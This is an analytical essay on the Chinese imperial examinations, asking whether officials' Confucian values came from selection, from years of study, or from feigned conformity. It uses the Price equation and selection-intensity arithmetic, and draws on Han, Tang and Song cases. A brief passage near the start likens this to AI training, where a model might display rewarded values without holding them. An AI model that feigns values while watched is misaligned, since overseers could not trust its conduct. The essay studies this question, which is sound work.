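# Selection and socialization in examination systems: how officials came to hold their values

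## The examinations, and two ways they could shape officials' values

The Chinese civil service examinations, or keju, were written tests that imperial governments used to choose many of their officials. They took shape around 600 CE, became the main route into government under the Song dynasty (960–1279) and lasted until the Qing dynasty abolished them in 1905. From the fourteenth century, the orthodox answers followed Way learning, the moral philosophy of Cheng Yi (1033–1107) and Zhu Xi (1130–1200), which English writers often call Neo-Confucianism. Candidates spent their youth studying ancient texts about ritual, history and right conduct, and then wrote essays on them under guard.

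Historians often describe the officials who passed the examinations as sharing deference to parents and rulers, respect for ritual, and a belief that governing is a moral task. If they did share these values, the examinations could have caused this in two ways. Examiners rejected most candidates, so they may have selected men who already held the values. Preparation also took many years, so the study itself may have instilled them, in men who failed as well as in those who passed. Alternatively, candidates may have learned what to write and say without changing what they believed.

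The best way for a government to get upright officials depends on which explanation is right. If the test selected people who were already upright, the government should improve the test. If studying for it made them upright, the government should focus on schooling. If the officials were only pretending, it needs inspectors. People who train artificial intelligence systems face a similar problem, because training may favour behaviour that a model could already produce or may form new motives.

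### From the county hall to the palace

Under the Ming (1368–1644) and Qing (1644–1911) dynasties, candidates took local, provincial, metropolitan and palace examinations in turn. The local stage had three tests, which the appendix to Peng's *Meritocracy Reimagined* lists as the county, prefectural and "college" examinations. A man who passed all three became a licentiate (*shengyuan*) and could sit the provincial examination. If he passed that, he became a provincial graduate (*juren*) and could travel to the capital for the metropolitan examination. Those who passed the metropolitan examination went on to the palace examination, where senior officials and the emperor ranked them again (Xue and Zhang 2025, *The Short- and Long-Run Effects of Affirmative Action*). They became *jinshi*, holders of the highest degree, and their final rank influenced their first appointment.

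The historian Benjamin Elman (2014) reports in *Late Traditional Chinese Civilization in Motion, 1400–1900* that some 1.5 million men sat the local tests under the Ming, about 75,000 sat the provincial examination and 6,000 sat the metropolitan. The 1.5 million were about 1 per cent of a population of at least 150 million (Elman's text has ten per cent, evidently a misplaced decimal point). Xue and Zhang cite a register of more than 51,000 jinshi, holders of the highest degree, from 201 sittings between 1371 and 1904, or roughly 250 a sitting.

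| Stage | Where and how often | Candidates per sitting, Ming | Standing gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local | 1,350 counties, every two years | about 1.5 million | Licentiate |
| Provincial | 17 provincial capitals, every three years | about 75,000 | Provincial graduate |
| Metropolitan | Beijing, every three years | about 6,000 | Entry to the palace examination |
| Palace | Beijing, after the metropolitan | about 250 (average, 1371–1904) | Jinshi |

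About one local candidate in twenty reached the provincial hall, and about one in 6,000 became a jinshi. These are rates per sitting, so they understate a man's chances of eventually passing, because candidates came back. Elman describes emperors worrying over the number of men past eighty in the local halls, and grandfathers who, after decades of failure, sat the same licensing test as their grandsons. Men who kept trying also spent many more years studying the books.

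Passing the local stage did not usually lead to office. Elman estimates that there were about 30,000 licentiates in 1400 and perhaps 500,000 in 1600, while the empire employed some 20,000 officials. As licentiates multiplied, their degree lost value, and only a higher one brought a post. Elman writes that 5% of candidates saw their hopes realized, but on his own figures that is the share who passed the local stage. According to the publisher's description of *Civil Examinations and Meritocracy in Late Imperial China* (Elman 2013), 1% completed the course that earned a post in the administration, which is closer to the share who gained office.

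Estimates of the number of local candidates in the Qing differ widely. Elman gives 4.5 million local candidates by 1850 and 150,000 at the provincial stage. A historical essay in Inference puts the local candidates of 1850 at about 2 million, and Xue and Zhang report about 3 million a year late in the century, or one adult man in fifty. An earlier book by Elman gives one to two million every other year for the late imperial period. Depending on the figure used, between 3% and 8% of local candidates in 1850 went on to the provincial examination. The calculation later in this section changes fairly little across that range.

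The syllabus was based on the Four Books and the older Five Classics. The Four Books were the *Analects* of Confucius, the *Mencius* and two short treatises, the *Great Learning* and the *Doctrine of the Mean*. The Five Classics were the *Changes*, the *Documents*, the *Poetry*, the *Rites* and the *Spring and Autumn Annals*. In the late 1780s a provincial or metropolitan candidate sat three sessions, whose format Peng reproduces. In the first he explained three quotations from the Four Books and composed a poem, in the second he explained quotations from the Classics, and in the third he wrote five essays on policy questions. Composing a poem was not part of the examinations from 1370 to 1756, and until 1787 a candidate needed only one of the Five Classics.

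Preparation began in childhood with memorization, moved on to reading and ended with composition. According to Elman, wealthy families marked a boy's progress toward adulthood by the texts he had mastered. The capping ceremony, held between the ages of sixteen and twenty-one, implied that he knew all of the Four Books and one Classic, which before 1756 was the minimum needed to compete. A candidate who reached the last round had typically spent nearly two decades on the examinations.

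Little of this teaching happened in government schools. The dynasty maintained a school in each county, but Elman calls these schools in name only, where licentiates waited for the next examination. Boys learned at home or in schools run by lineages, charities and temples. The essay in Inference adds that central governments generally prescribed no curriculum. They fixed the procedures and the kinds of essay, and tutors and publishers worked out how to prepare for them. Elman does speak of an imperial curriculum, but the two accounts differ less than they seem to, since a fixed examination on fixed texts limits what a tutor can teach. The throne therefore controlled selection directly but shaped study only indirectly, through families who chose what their sons would recite based partly on what examiners wanted.

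The candidates were also unrepresentative of the population. The rules excluded women, clergy, government clerks and people in occupations the law counted as "mean". Peasants, artisans and traders made up 90% of the population, but Elman finds that they were not among the highest graduates, since a boy had to study classical Chinese for years before he could attempt even the first test. Wealth and family ambition had therefore narrowed the pool of boys well before the examinations began.

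### Officials who came in by other doors

Much of the later argument depends on the fact that many officials never passed the higher examinations, and some passed none. In *The Myth of Meritocracy*, the political scientist Peng Peng used local gazetteers, the encyclopedic histories that counties and provinces compiled about themselves, to find how 9,380 Qing prefects entered office. (A prefect governed a prefecture, the tier between county and province.) Of these, 57% came through the examinations. Another 13% bought their way in with contributions of cash, grain, livestock or military supplies. About 4% inherited eligibility from their fathers, and 2% entered through battlefield promotion, personal recommendation or similar routes. The remaining 23% were Manchus, members of the ruling ethnic group, whom the dynasty allowed to bypass the ordinary examinations. The shares add up to 99% because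 of rounding.

"Through the examinations" covers men with a wide range of degrees. In the appendix to her article, Peng counts 898 jinshi and 684 provincial graduates among some 2,860 degrees on the examination side. Nearly all the others are lower titles, many of them held by "tribute students", licentiates whom the state had promoted without their passing the provincial examination. If the same proportions hold for all her prefects, fewer than one in five was a jinshi. The appendix covers only about 3,800 men with a recorded title, well short of the total of 9,380. Still, three-quarters of them fall on the examination side and about a sixth under purchase, which almost exactly matches her published percentages once the Manchus are excluded. This match gives some support to the percentages, but less to the total.

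Men who bought their way in are the obvious comparison group, but their backgrounds varied. Zhang's *Power for a Price*, a study of the Qing trade in appointments, uses a list of more than 10,900 men who bought offices in 1798, and describes purchase as a way to become an official while avoiding the competitive examinations. Yet several dozen of the men Peng classifies as purchasers held titles that licentiates acquired by paying for a higher standing, so they had studied for years and passed the local tests. Xue and Zhang note that purchased degrees became more common in the eighteenth and especially the nineteenth century, as the state needed revenue, so purchasers in 1850 may have differed from those in 1700.

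Selection continued even after men became jinshi. *Meritocracy and the Networks It Forged* traces which of 24,269 men in 112 Qing national examinations rose to the top of government. Strong performance raised a man's chances, but so did ties to a powerful examiner, and the two reinforced each other. Whatever high officials had in common may partly reflect patrons' preferences as well as examiners' marks.

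Peng (2025) argues in *Meritocracy Reimagined* that the examinations fell short of meritocracy, which she defines as requiring tests of administrative and technical skill and equal competition for office, but that they still served the state by promoting loyalty and a shared elite worldview. In her own summary of the article, she goes further and writes that officials "didn't just follow the rules—they internalized them". Her evidence for this claim concerns the routes into office and the words of the classics. The classics' emphasis on virtue shows what candidates had to read, but not whether the reading changed them. The claim also cannot easily explain why the state could manage with so many prefects who had not entered through the examinations, unless those men acquired the same outlook elsewhere.

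### One upright official, three histories

*Selection* changes a group's average values entirely through whom the examiners admit, without changing any individual's values. *Socialization* changes individuals' values through study, work or the company they keep. *Feigned conformity* is saying and doing what brings a reward without holding the values those words and actions express. Its opposite, *internalization*, is holding a value so that it guides conduct even when nobody is watching or rewarding it.

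Internalization describes how a person holds a value, not where he got it. A boy may have internalized honesty from his grandmother, or from reading the *Mencius* at fifteen. An official with internalized values could therefore be a product of selection or of socialization, whereas if an official only feigned the values, neither process acted on his actual values. The phrase "the examinations made officials internalize Confucian values" can obscure this distinction because it combines two claims, that the officials really held the values and that the examinations instilled them.

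Suppose a county magistrate sends back a merchant's silver, writes an essay about it quoting Mencius on righteousness and profit, and becomes known for his honesty. Perhaps he grew up in a scrupulous household and would have refused the silver even without an education, in which case the examiners merely selected a man who was already honest. Or perhaps he was as greedy as most boys, and fifteen years of reciting and explaining the sages made him ashamed to take the money. Or he may have calculated that the merchant talks too much, that his superior is looking for someone to denounce, and that a reputation for honesty is worth more in the long run than one box of silver.

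The refusal, the essay and the reputation are the same in all three possible histories. To tell the histories apart, we would need to know what the official was like as a boy, what became of the boys who studied beside him and failed, or what he does after he retires. More examples of upright officials would not help, since each has the same three possible histories. A more detailed record of this one man would not help much either if all of it dates from years when his superiors could reward or punish him.

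The three can also occur together, in one bureaucracy and in one person. Elman writes that elite education entailed "long-term internalization of orthodox thought", but he also describes Way learning under the Mongols as orthodox more in name than in practice, and finds that dissenting views proliferated among the educated under the Ming. These observations are compatible because some men may have believed all of the orthodoxy and others very little, and a single man may have been sincere about filial piety but cynical about taxes. It therefore makes sense to ask how much each mechanism contributed, and for selection and socialization that question can be stated exactly.

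### Dividing the difference

George Price published the tool in 1970 for evolutionary biology, where people use it to track how a trait changes between generations. It applies to any group from which some members go forward and others drop out. Call everyone who begins preparing for the examinations a starter, and suppose that we could score each starter's commitment to some value, honesty in office for example. Write *z* for his score at the start and Δ*z* for the amount by which it changes during study. Write *w* = 1 if he eventually passes and becomes an official, and *w* = 0 if he does not. Then:

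officials' mean value − starters' mean value = Cov(*w*, *z*) / mean(*w*) + E(*w*·Δ*z*) / mean(*w*)

Here E is the average over all starters, and Cov is the covariance, which is positive when the men who pass tend to have higher starting scores. The first term is the contribution of selection, which is how far the successful men's average score exceeded that of all starters before any teaching. The second is the average change among the men who passed.

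An official's final value is *z* + Δ*z*. Multiplying by *w* removes everyone who failed, so the officials' mean is E(*w*(*z* + Δ*z*)) / mean(*w*), which is the sum of E(*w*·*z*) / mean(*w*) and E(*w*·Δ*z*) / mean(*w*). By the definition of covariance, E(*w*·*z*) equals Cov(*w*, *z*) plus mean(*w*) times mean(*z*). Substituting this and subtracting the starters' mean, mean(*z*), gives the equation. It is an accounting identity, so it holds for any numbers and requires no assumptions about China, human nature or examinations.

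In a hypothetical group of 100 people who begin studying for the examinations, 40 score 6 and 60 score 4, so the mean is 4.8. Four people from the first group and three from the second pass. Studying raises everyone's score by one point.

The seven who pass began with an average of (4 × 6 + 3 × 4) / 7, or 5.14. Selection therefore contributes 0.34, the difference between that average and the starters' mean of 4.8. (In the formula, the covariance is 0.36 − 0.07 × 4.8 = 0.024, and dividing by the pass rate of 0.07 gives 0.34.) Study contributes exactly 1.0. The officials end up with a mean of 6.14, a gain of 1.34 over the starters, and about a quarter of that gain comes from selection.

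The examination in this example favors high scorers, who are twice as likely to pass as low scorers (10% against 5%), but selection raises the average by only a third of a point. Even if all seven places had gone to men who began at 6, selection would have added only 1.2 points, because it cannot raise the average above the highest starting score among the candidates. An observer who knew the starting scores and found officials averaging 6.14 could therefore conclude that selection alone did not produce that average. This test isn't possible for Ming China, because nobody surveyed the boys there to record their starting scores.

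Three complications come with the equation, and each of them returns when one tries to read real evidence.

The split between selection and socialization depends on when we first measure the men's values. If we first measure our hundred men as they enter the examination hall, after their years of study, they average 5.8 and the officials average 6.14. The difference is now 0.34, all of it due to selection, because the starting values already include the effect of study. A historian who compares successful candidates with other candidates on the day of the test therefore measures only selection, whether or not he intends to. Measuring earlier has its own difficulty, since families who started a son on the classics at seven may have differed in their values from families who sent a son to work on the farm. Any such difference would also be a form of selection, though not one made by the examiners.

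The study term can also include some selection. Suppose that all 100 starters score 5, that study raises twenty of them by three points and leaves the other eighty unchanged, and that the ten men who pass all come from the twenty. The first term is zero, because the men who passed started with the same score as everyone else. The second is 3, but study raised the average starter by only 0.6. The other 2.4 comes from the examiners passing only men whom study had changed. Socialization did occur by the definitions above, since some individuals changed. But if a government read the 3 as the effect of schooling and gave another hundred boys the same lessons without an examination, their average gain would be only 0.6.

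Finally, the arithmetic is exact only for what we score. Feigned conformity does not enter the calculation if *z* is the value a man holds. But an essay or an official's record of service can show only the value he displays, and if *z* is that value, a man who learned to write like a sage but changed in no other way gains a point just as a convert does. A hundred such men would give the same results as in the example, 0.34 for selection and 1.0 for study, so an apparent effect of study on values may be an effect only on how candidates write.

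### How weak a filter can be

An examination that passed only 5% or 1% of candidates selected men who were very unusual in whatever it measured. How unusual they were in other traits depended on how closely those traits correlated with their scores.

The standard way to work this out is to suppose that examination scores and the value in question both follow the bell-shaped normal distribution and are jointly normal, with a correlation of *r* between them. A correlation of 1 would mean that the score was a perfect measure of the value, and 0 that it was useless as one. A man who scores one standard deviation above average can then expect, on average, to stand *r* standard deviations above average in the value. The men who pass have some average score of their own, and its distance above the mean of all candidates, in standard deviations, is the *selection intensity*, *i*. So:

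mean value of those who pass − mean value of candidates = *r* × *i*

The intensity, *i*, depends only on the share who pass. It is the height of the normal curve at the pass mark divided by that share. If 5% pass, the mark lies 1.64 standard deviations above the mean, where the curve has a height of 0.103. This makes *i* 2.06. If 1% pass, *i* is 2.67.

With *r* = 0.1, those who pass exceed the average candidate in the value by about 0.21 standard deviations at a 5% pass rate and about 0.27 at 1%. This means that about 58 of every hundred men who pass at the 5% rate are above the average candidate, and about 61 at the 1% rate, compared with 50 under a lottery. If the whole ladder were a single cut that passed one man in 6,000, the jinshi at the top would still exceed the starters by less than 0.4 standard deviations on average.

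Making the test harder adds little to the shift because selection intensity rises slowly as the pass rate falls. Cutting the pass rate from 5% to 1% increases the shift by less than a third, whereas doubling the correlation doubles it. With *r* = 0.5, the successful men would average about one standard deviation above the candidates as a whole at a 5% pass rate, and 1.33 above at 1%. If the papers did track honesty or loyalty that closely, selection could account for a great deal. The argument about selection therefore depends mostly on *r*, that is, on what the papers rewarded. The uncertainty over the number of Qing candidates matters much less. Raising the local pass rate of 1850 across its whole range, from about 3% to about 8%, reduces the shift at *r* = 0.1 only from about 0.22 to 0.19.

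There is reason to think that *r* was modest for any personal quality, whatever the essays were about. Elman's encyclopedia article *Examination Systems, China* reports that examiners did not have time to read each essay carefully and that final rankings were haphazard. Random marking weakens the link between a candidate's result and his qualities, including his character. Regional quotas weakened that link further if character was unrelated to province. Xue and Zhang describe how, from 1712, the metropolitan examination allotted passes in proportion to the number of candidates from each province, to help places such as Guizhou, which had produced nine jinshi in sixty years. A paper good enough to pass a candidate from one province might therefore fail a candidate from another.

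Resitting also lowers the estimated shift in values. If one man in five eventually passed a given stage, the selection intensity for that stage is 1.40 rather than the 2.06 of a single sitting with a 5% pass rate, and the shift at *r* = 0.1 falls to 0.14. But a system that let men try for decades also selected for persistence, which may have been more closely correlated with belief in the enterprise than marks were. If so, willingness to resit was the real filter, and the calculation from examination scores understates the effect of selection. This remains only a possibility, because no figure exists for either correlation.

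The formula uses the values men held before the examiners chose among them, and it does not show that study changed those values. If the examinations filtered only weakly for values but officials still held similar ones, that would suggest something besides selection made them alike. It could have been the books, the company of other officials, or answering to the same superiors.

### What each mechanism predicts

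Upright conduct in office is consistent with every account, so the useful evidence comes from cases where their predictions differ. Men who failed had years of the same study but did not gain final admission. In the invented example, they finish at 5.77, close to the officials' 6.14 and well above the 4.8 at which everyone began. If study had done nothing, they would have stayed just below 4.8. Officials who entered by purchase, inheritance or Manchu status skipped some or all of the filter, and many skipped some of the study, but they worked under the same superiors as other officials. Conduct after the rewards stop, such as in retirement, distinguishes men who held the values from men who only displayed them, but it does not show where the sincere men got theirs.

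The predictions are for each mechanism acting alone. Socialization needs two entries in some places, because either studying the books or holding office could have shaped officials' values.

| Mechanism | Failed candidates | Officials who entered by other routes | Conduct once rewards stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selection | Keep the values they started with; on average weaker than those of men who passed | Lack the distinctive values, unless some other filter chose for them | Continues |
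| Socialization | If study did it: close to men who passed, and unlike men who never studied. If office did it: little changed | If study did it: resemble examination officials only as far as they had studied. If office did it: grow more alike with years of service | Continues, perhaps fading slowly |
| Feigned conformity | Write and speak correctly while they still hope to pass; drop it when they give up | Behave like examination officials wherever the same superiors reward the same conduct | Lapses |

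## What the examinations filtered for

Selection could shape officials' values only to the extent that success depended on those values or on something correlated with them. Nobody can now measure that dependence, which is the correlation *r* in the filter formula, but it is possible to ask what anyone could have noticed about the men at each point where they dropped out. Most dropped out long before an examiner read their work, and fathers, uncles, neighbours and the men themselves made those decisions.

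### Before the first paper

Families chose which sons to educate. Elman describes how lineages, groups of kin who held land in common, spent their surplus on schooling because they needed members who could move easily among officials and speak for the group. A father with money for one student could pick the boy with the best memory. He also knew things about his sons that no examiner would learn, such as which of them lied. Families were therefore better placed than anyone to select for character, but probably few did. They paid for schooling to gain influence, and Elman judges that talented young men usually put career ahead of ideals. This stage most plausibly favoured obedience, since a boy who defied his father and tutor at ten was unlikely to still be studying at eighteen.

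The law excluded whole categories of people, so it could not assess individuals. A ban on clerks' sons keeps out bad character only if they tend to have worse character than other people's sons. The Ming let merchants' sons compete for the first time, so any moral suspicion of merchant families no longer barred their sons from the examinations.

Vouching came closer to judging the man. Inference mentions that candidates needed certificates of good family standing. Under the Qing, a licentiate also vouched for each boy at the local tests, attesting to his identity and that he did not come from a barred occupation and was not in mourning for a parent. The mourning rule did concern conduct, since a son who hid his father's death to keep his seat had failed in a central Confucian duty. But guarantors could catch only misconduct that was already widely known. Even if they had known everything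 and turned away the worst 2% of applicants on some normally distributed measure of honesty, the average of those who remained would have risen by only 0.05 standard deviations, a quarter of the gain from the weak filter with *r* = 0.1 at a 5% pass rate.

Each candidate who failed decided for himself whether to try again. Under the Song, the share who passed the prefectural examination fell from about half in 1009 to about one in 200 in 1275. Retaking it improved a candidate's chance of eventually passing, even if examiners chose at random. If the chance of passing is one in twenty each time, a man has a 14% chance of passing within three attempts and a 40% chance within ten. The men who could try ten times had money, patient relatives, faith in the books they studied, or no other trade.

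A candidate's persistence is hard to read as a sign of his values, because both love of the sages and hope of a salary would bring him back to the examination hall. *China's Meritocratic Examinations and the Ideal of Virtuous Talents* (Xiao and Li, 2013) reports Zhu Xi's complaint that the state academies only encouraged students' desire for personal gain. If he was right, the men who persisted longest may have included some of the greediest.

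### The filial and incorrupt

Chinese governments tried to select officials directly for their conduct long before they relied on essays. Xiao and Li trace the ideal to a story about the legendary king Yao, who chose Shun as his successor because Shun had kept the peace with a father who lacked virtue, an inconsiderate stepmother and an arrogant brother. The reasoning was that a man who could not live well with his own family was unlikely to work well with anyone else.

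The Han dynasty (202 BCE–220 CE) turned this into a procedure. Local officials nominated men for office under several headings, one of which was "filial and incorrupt" (*xiaolian*), for people who served their parents well and for minor government employees who had stayed honest. The method drew on what neighbours knew, which a written examination cannot do. According to Xiao and Li, the court under Emperor Wu (141–87 BCE) treated a district's ability to produce such people as a sign that its officials governed well. Officials therefore had a reason to exaggerate their nominees' virtue, or to nominate men who lacked it.

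The official history of the Later Han records a case of what could follow. Zhao Xuan buried his parents, left the tomb passage open and lived inside it in mourning for more than twenty years. The district praised him, and local officials repeatedly invited him to serve. Then the governor, Chen Fan, asked about Zhao's wife and children, and punished him on learning that he had fathered five children during the mourning, when custom required him to abstain from sex.

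A second story in the same history is harder to judge. Xu Wu, who had already won a nomination, wanted his two younger brothers to rise as well. He divided the family estate and took the best land for himself. His brothers accepted this without complaint, the neighbours admired them for yielding and despised Xu as greedy, and both brothers received nominations. Xu then gathered the relatives, explained what he had done and handed over the property. He had certainly staged the evidence of his brothers' virtue. But he had sacrificed his own good name for them, and they really had yielded, unless they were in on the plan.

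By the end of the dynasty people were repeating a rhyme about a man nominated for his filial piety whose father lived in a separate house. The court had already changed the procedure in 132 CE, after which nominees normally had to be at least forty and take a written test, on the classics for scholars and on drafting official documents for clerks. Xiao and Li describe the tests of this period as a check on competence. The tests also gave the court evidence it could verify itself, whereas it still had to take the nominator's word for a nominee's filial piety.

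The next attempt went wrong because the judges were partial, without any candidate having to fake a virtue. From about 220, under the successor state of Wei, an official called a rectifier graded the educated men of his home district from one to nine, and the grade largely fixed how high a man could rise. Rectifiers came from the leading families, because those families knew the district. They gave high grades to their own relatives, who entered government in good posts and later helped choose the next rectifiers, so the grades came to follow pedigree.

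### What a Tang examiner knew

In 622 the Tang dynasty allowed men to put themselves forward for the examinations. Examiners still knew whose papers they were reading. Candidates sent them writing samples beforehand, and examiners could properly consider reputation and character. Passing did not by itself bring a post. Xiao and Li describe a further screening under the early Tang emperors that assessed moral character, using criteria that included deportment, eloquence, calligraphy and knowledge of the law.

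Some examiners believed they could see character in prose. According to a Tang compendium of institutions (the chapter is on the Chinese Text Project as *選舉五*), an examiner in 648 failed Zhang Changling and another candidate whose talent was the talk of the capital. When the emperor asked why, the examiner replied that they were brilliant with words but frivolous in manner and showy in their writing. He said they would never make good officials, and that if he promoted them, younger men would copy them. The emperor was impressed, and the compiler adds that both men turned out as predicted.

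The examiner gave two reasons for failing the two candidates. The first is about selection, and assumes that a showy style reveals a shallow man. The second is about what the next generation would learn to imitate, and would hold even if both candidates had excellent character. The reported outcome only weakly supports his judgment of them, because a compiler who admired the examiner had reason to remember the story that way, and failing before the whole court could itself have hurt either man's career.

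Han Yu (768–824), the most influential prose writer of the age, supplied a theory that would justify such judgements. He compared a person's vital energy to water and his words to things floating on it. He thought only a man who had cultivated himself had enough of this energy to write well, so good writing was a sign of moral effort. Xiao and Li think he overstated the link, and that good writing may indicate discipline but is not a reliable measure of character. The theory also does not easily explain Zhang Changling, whose brilliance nobody disputed. If a frivolous man could write brilliant prose, the examiner needed some other way to distinguish writing that showed good character from writing that was merely skilful, and that depended on his taste.

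Selecting candidates by reputation rewarded connections as well as character. In the early Tang, Zhang Chujin won his district's nomination but offered to give it up to his brother, who he said was more talented. Xu Shiji, one of the dynasty's founding grandees, admired the gesture and had both brothers nominated. They were related to another founding grandee. People in the early Tang saw this as a story about humility and a good eye for talent, but attitudes towards such connections later hardened. In 789 the emperor demoted an examiner for passing too many sons of powerful officials, and several of his ninth-century successors struck such men off the lists. In 985, under the Song, Emperor Taizong revoked the degrees of relatives of three senior officials. He said that even if they had passed on merit, people would think he was playing favourites.

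### Sealed names and copied scripts

The Song dealt with favouritism by making examination papers anonymous. Clerks began covering candidates' names before the papers went to the examiners, first in the palace examination in 992 and then, over the following decades, at lower levels down to the prefectures. Later, other clerks recopied the papers so that nobody could recognize the handwriting. The court also forbade candidates to circulate their essays and poems in the capital beforehand. An examiner who wanted to pass his nephew could no longer identify the paper unless the two had agreed on a phrase to include in it.

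The Song reform made the marking fairer, but it also hid candidates' conduct from the examiners. An examiner could not know whether the author of a fine essay on filial piety had nursed his mother or turned her out of the house. Before the reform, a candidate's character could affect his result through what his paper revealed and through what the examiner had heard about him. The reform removed the second influence. How much information about character was lost depends on how much of the gossip had concerned character rather than family, and the repeated Tang scandals over officials' sons suggest that a good deal of it concerned family.

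Examiners still tried to judge a candidate's character from his essay. The historical essay in Inference reports that from the Song to the Qing they expected a candidate who had explained a passage in the voice of a sage to go on and show his own intentions. Critics valued the form because it let them judge how far he had developed himself. Zhu Xi went further when he held a local post in the 1150s. Instead of setting his students the usual review of texts and precedents, he asked what they were learning now and what they would put into practice later. An earnest student might have found that hard to answer, while one with no convictions probably found it easy. Zhu Xi could check the answer against what he knew of the student, but an examiner reading a sealed and recopied paper could not.

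### Promotion through the schools

Dissatisfaction with this arrangement led to the most ambitious attempt to make conduct a criterion for selection again. *The Politics of Higher Education* (Chu 2020) traces this attempt at the Imperial University in Kaifeng, the Song capital. In 1044 the reformer Fan Zhongyan argued that nobody could check whether a scholar deserved his reputation, because the government did not examine men in their home districts. He wanted local teachers to teach local students, and county and prefectural officials to watch how the students behaved. He also required candidates to study at the Imperial University before sitting the examinations, but these rules did not last long after he fell from power in 1045.

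Wang Anshi (1021–1086), Emperor Shenzong's chief minister, tried again on a larger scale. In 1071 he divided the Imperial University into three halls. Students advanced from the outer hall to the inner and then the upper hall through repeated tests and their teachers' reports on their conduct. The best students in the upper hall could receive office without sitting the ordinary examinations. This design addressed a weakness of the written papers, because teachers would see a student over months or years, including on days when he was not performing for a judge from the capital.

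According to *Human nature and governance* (Qiao, 2021), Wang also believed that rules imposed on behaviour from outside could plant the state's values so firmly in people's hearts that they would act on them without reflection. On this reading, he wanted the halls to change students as well as measure them better. If the halls had produced upright officials, nobody could have told from the graduates alone how much was due to selection.

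The scheme ran into trouble over what counted as a good student. *北宋太學蘇嘉案考釋* (朱, 2013), an article on the Su Jia case, describes a policy question that a university teacher named Yan Fu set in about 1071 on two rulers who had overturned existing institutions, the usurper Wang Mang and Empress Wu of the Tang. Su Jia, a student, fiercely attacked their reforms, and most of the teachers agreed with him and gave his paper top marks. Wang Anshi and his allies, who were carrying out their own reforms, took this as an attack on current policy that the teachers had encouraged, and used the case to overhaul the teaching staff.

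Factions now had a reason to control how teachers judged their students. Under the ordinary examinations, a faction that wanted sympathetic graduates had to influence a panel of examiners who served once and then dispersed. In a school that promoted men into office, it could appoint the teachers. Reports on conduct were especially open to factional influence, since a teacher who thought the reforms wicked and one who thought them necessary would disagree about whether an outspoken student had shown integrity or insolence.

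Wang's opponents reversed many of his policies after Shenzong died in 1085, and his followers restored them in the 1090s. Under Emperor Huizong (r. 1100–1125), the minister Cai Jing began extending the three halls to prefectural and county schools in 1102. In 1104 the court moved to end the prefectural examinations, so that schools would become the only regular route to office. In 1107 it added selection by "eight virtues": filial piety, respect between brothers, harmony with one's father's kin, good relations with kin by marriage, good faith toward friends, charity toward neighbours, loyalty to the ruler, and a grasp of the difference between duty and profit. Local officials investigated and vouched for the men they proposed. Someone with all eight virtues could enter the upper hall of the Imperial University without an examination.

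The arrangement lasted until 1121, when the court brought back the ordinary examinations in the prefectures and kept the three halls only at the university. Cai Jing had left office the year before, and the government was paying for a war against the rebel Fang La in the southeast as well as supporting students in schools across the empire. Cost and factional politics are probably enough to explain the decision. The court was not judging whether school graduates behaved better than examination graduates, and I know of no Song attempt to compare them.

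### Su Shi's objection

The poet and official Su Shi (1037–1101) had opposed the whole approach in a memorial written during the debate that led to the three halls. He argued that a ruler who wants virtue should cultivate it in himself and make his likes and dislikes plain. If he instead creates a category for virtuous men and recruits from it, he teaches his subjects to pretend. If he selects for filial piety, the brave will cut flesh from their thighs to feed a sick parent, and the timid will camp beside a parent's tomb. If he selects for frugality, men will drive broken carts behind starved horses and wear rags.

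He wrote that poems and policy essays were both useless for government. The dynasty's founders had kept them because no procedure for choosing men did better, and a great many famous ministers had entered office that way. In Chu's account, he thought the emperor's choice of who oversaw the selection mattered more.

Zhao Xuan in his tomb fits Su Shi's description, so the prediction had a precedent. Virtue can still carry information when it is rewarded. Suppose that a naturally frugal man gives up 2 units of comfort by living plainly for years, and a lover of luxury gives up 8. If the prize is worth 5, only the frugal man will live plainly, and his broken cart is good evidence of his frugality. If the prize is worth 10, both men will live plainly, and the selector learns nothing from the cart. A village honour might therefore pick out frugal people quite well. Su Shi's argument is strongest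 for government office, because it was the largest prize in the society.

Any trained candidate could praise frugality, so an essay on virtue did not prove that its author was virtuous. But a good essay written under guard did prove that its author could write one, since literary skill is hard to fake on the day. A government could therefore use the essay as a test of skill only.

The Song partly addressed this problem through sponsorship, which it used alongside the examinations to promote serving officials. Xiao and Li describe how approved sponsors recommended men for their vigour, discipline, caution and freedom from corruption, and were then held responsible for how they performed. A sponsor had usually seen more of a man than a staged act, and he stood to suffer if he was wrong. Sponsorship was weaker against misconduct that appeared late. Xiao and Li ask how much blame a sponsor should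 bear if his protégé turns corrupt five or ten years later, and a man who pretends to be honest to gain a post has good reason to wait before acting corruptly.

### What success is known to have tracked

The dynasties recorded their candidates' families and home districts, but none recorded their values. Biographical records cover some 74,000 jinshi between the tenth century and 1903. Among them, a man's odds of finishing in the first three places of his examination were 108% higher if his father had held office, and 37% higher for each increase of one standard deviation in the population density of his home district.

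The first figure makes the advantage sound larger than it is, because about 98% of officials' sons who became jinshi still finished outside the top three. In the raw numbers, 2.14% of them reached the top three, against 1.38% of the others, a difference of about 55%. Odds and probabilities are almost the same for events this rare, so the gap between 55% and 108% must come mainly from the statistical model, which compares men from the same period and allows for population density.

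The figures cover only men who had passed, so they compare the very best with the rest and leave out the millions who failed. If a poor man's son needed more talent than an official's son to become a jinshi at all, the poor men's sons on the list would be unusually able, and a comparison within the list would understate the advantage of birth. The advantage birth gave in rank mostly declined from the Song to the end of the Ming, while the advantage of coming from a densely populated district grew.

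Xiao and Li report that 157 (56%) of the 279 graduates of 1148 whose families are on record had no forebears in the civil service. According to Inference, men without officials among their immediate paternal forefathers made up more than half of the successful candidates under the Southern Song, but 49.5% under the Ming and only 37.6% under the Qing. So newcomers became rarer among the graduates even though, through the Ming at least, having an official father helped less and less with the final ranking. The two trends are compatible because the first concerns who passed and the second concerns who ranked at the top. Families without a recent official could still be wealthy or have well-placed uncles and in-laws.

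None of this measures values. Sons of officials may have learned a sense of public duty at home, in which case favouring them would also have selected for duty, but they may equally have learned how to take bribes without being caught. Population density is an even less direct indicator of character, and is probably a proxy for wealth, tutors and books.

### Tired examiners

Elman warns against inferring a coherent programme of indoctrination from the standards of weary examiners. Their haphazard marking also weakened selection, by an amount that can be calculated. Suppose a trait has a correlation of *r* with the marks that papers would receive from a perfectly careful reading, and the marks of two examiners who read the same papers independently have a correlation of *q*. The correlation between the trait and an actual mark is then *r* × √*q*. If *r* is 0.3 and *q* is 0.25, that correlation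 is 0.15. At a 5% pass rate, the men who passed would average 0.31 standard deviations above the average candidate in that trait, compared with 0.62 under careful marking.

Noise probably affected the ranking more than it affected the first cut. An examiner might be unable to rank 250 good essays reliably and still reject every paper that misquoted Mencius. The ranking cannot have been pure chance, since candidates whose fathers were officials placed higher. That advantage shrank over the centuries, which fits Elman's description of the later period.

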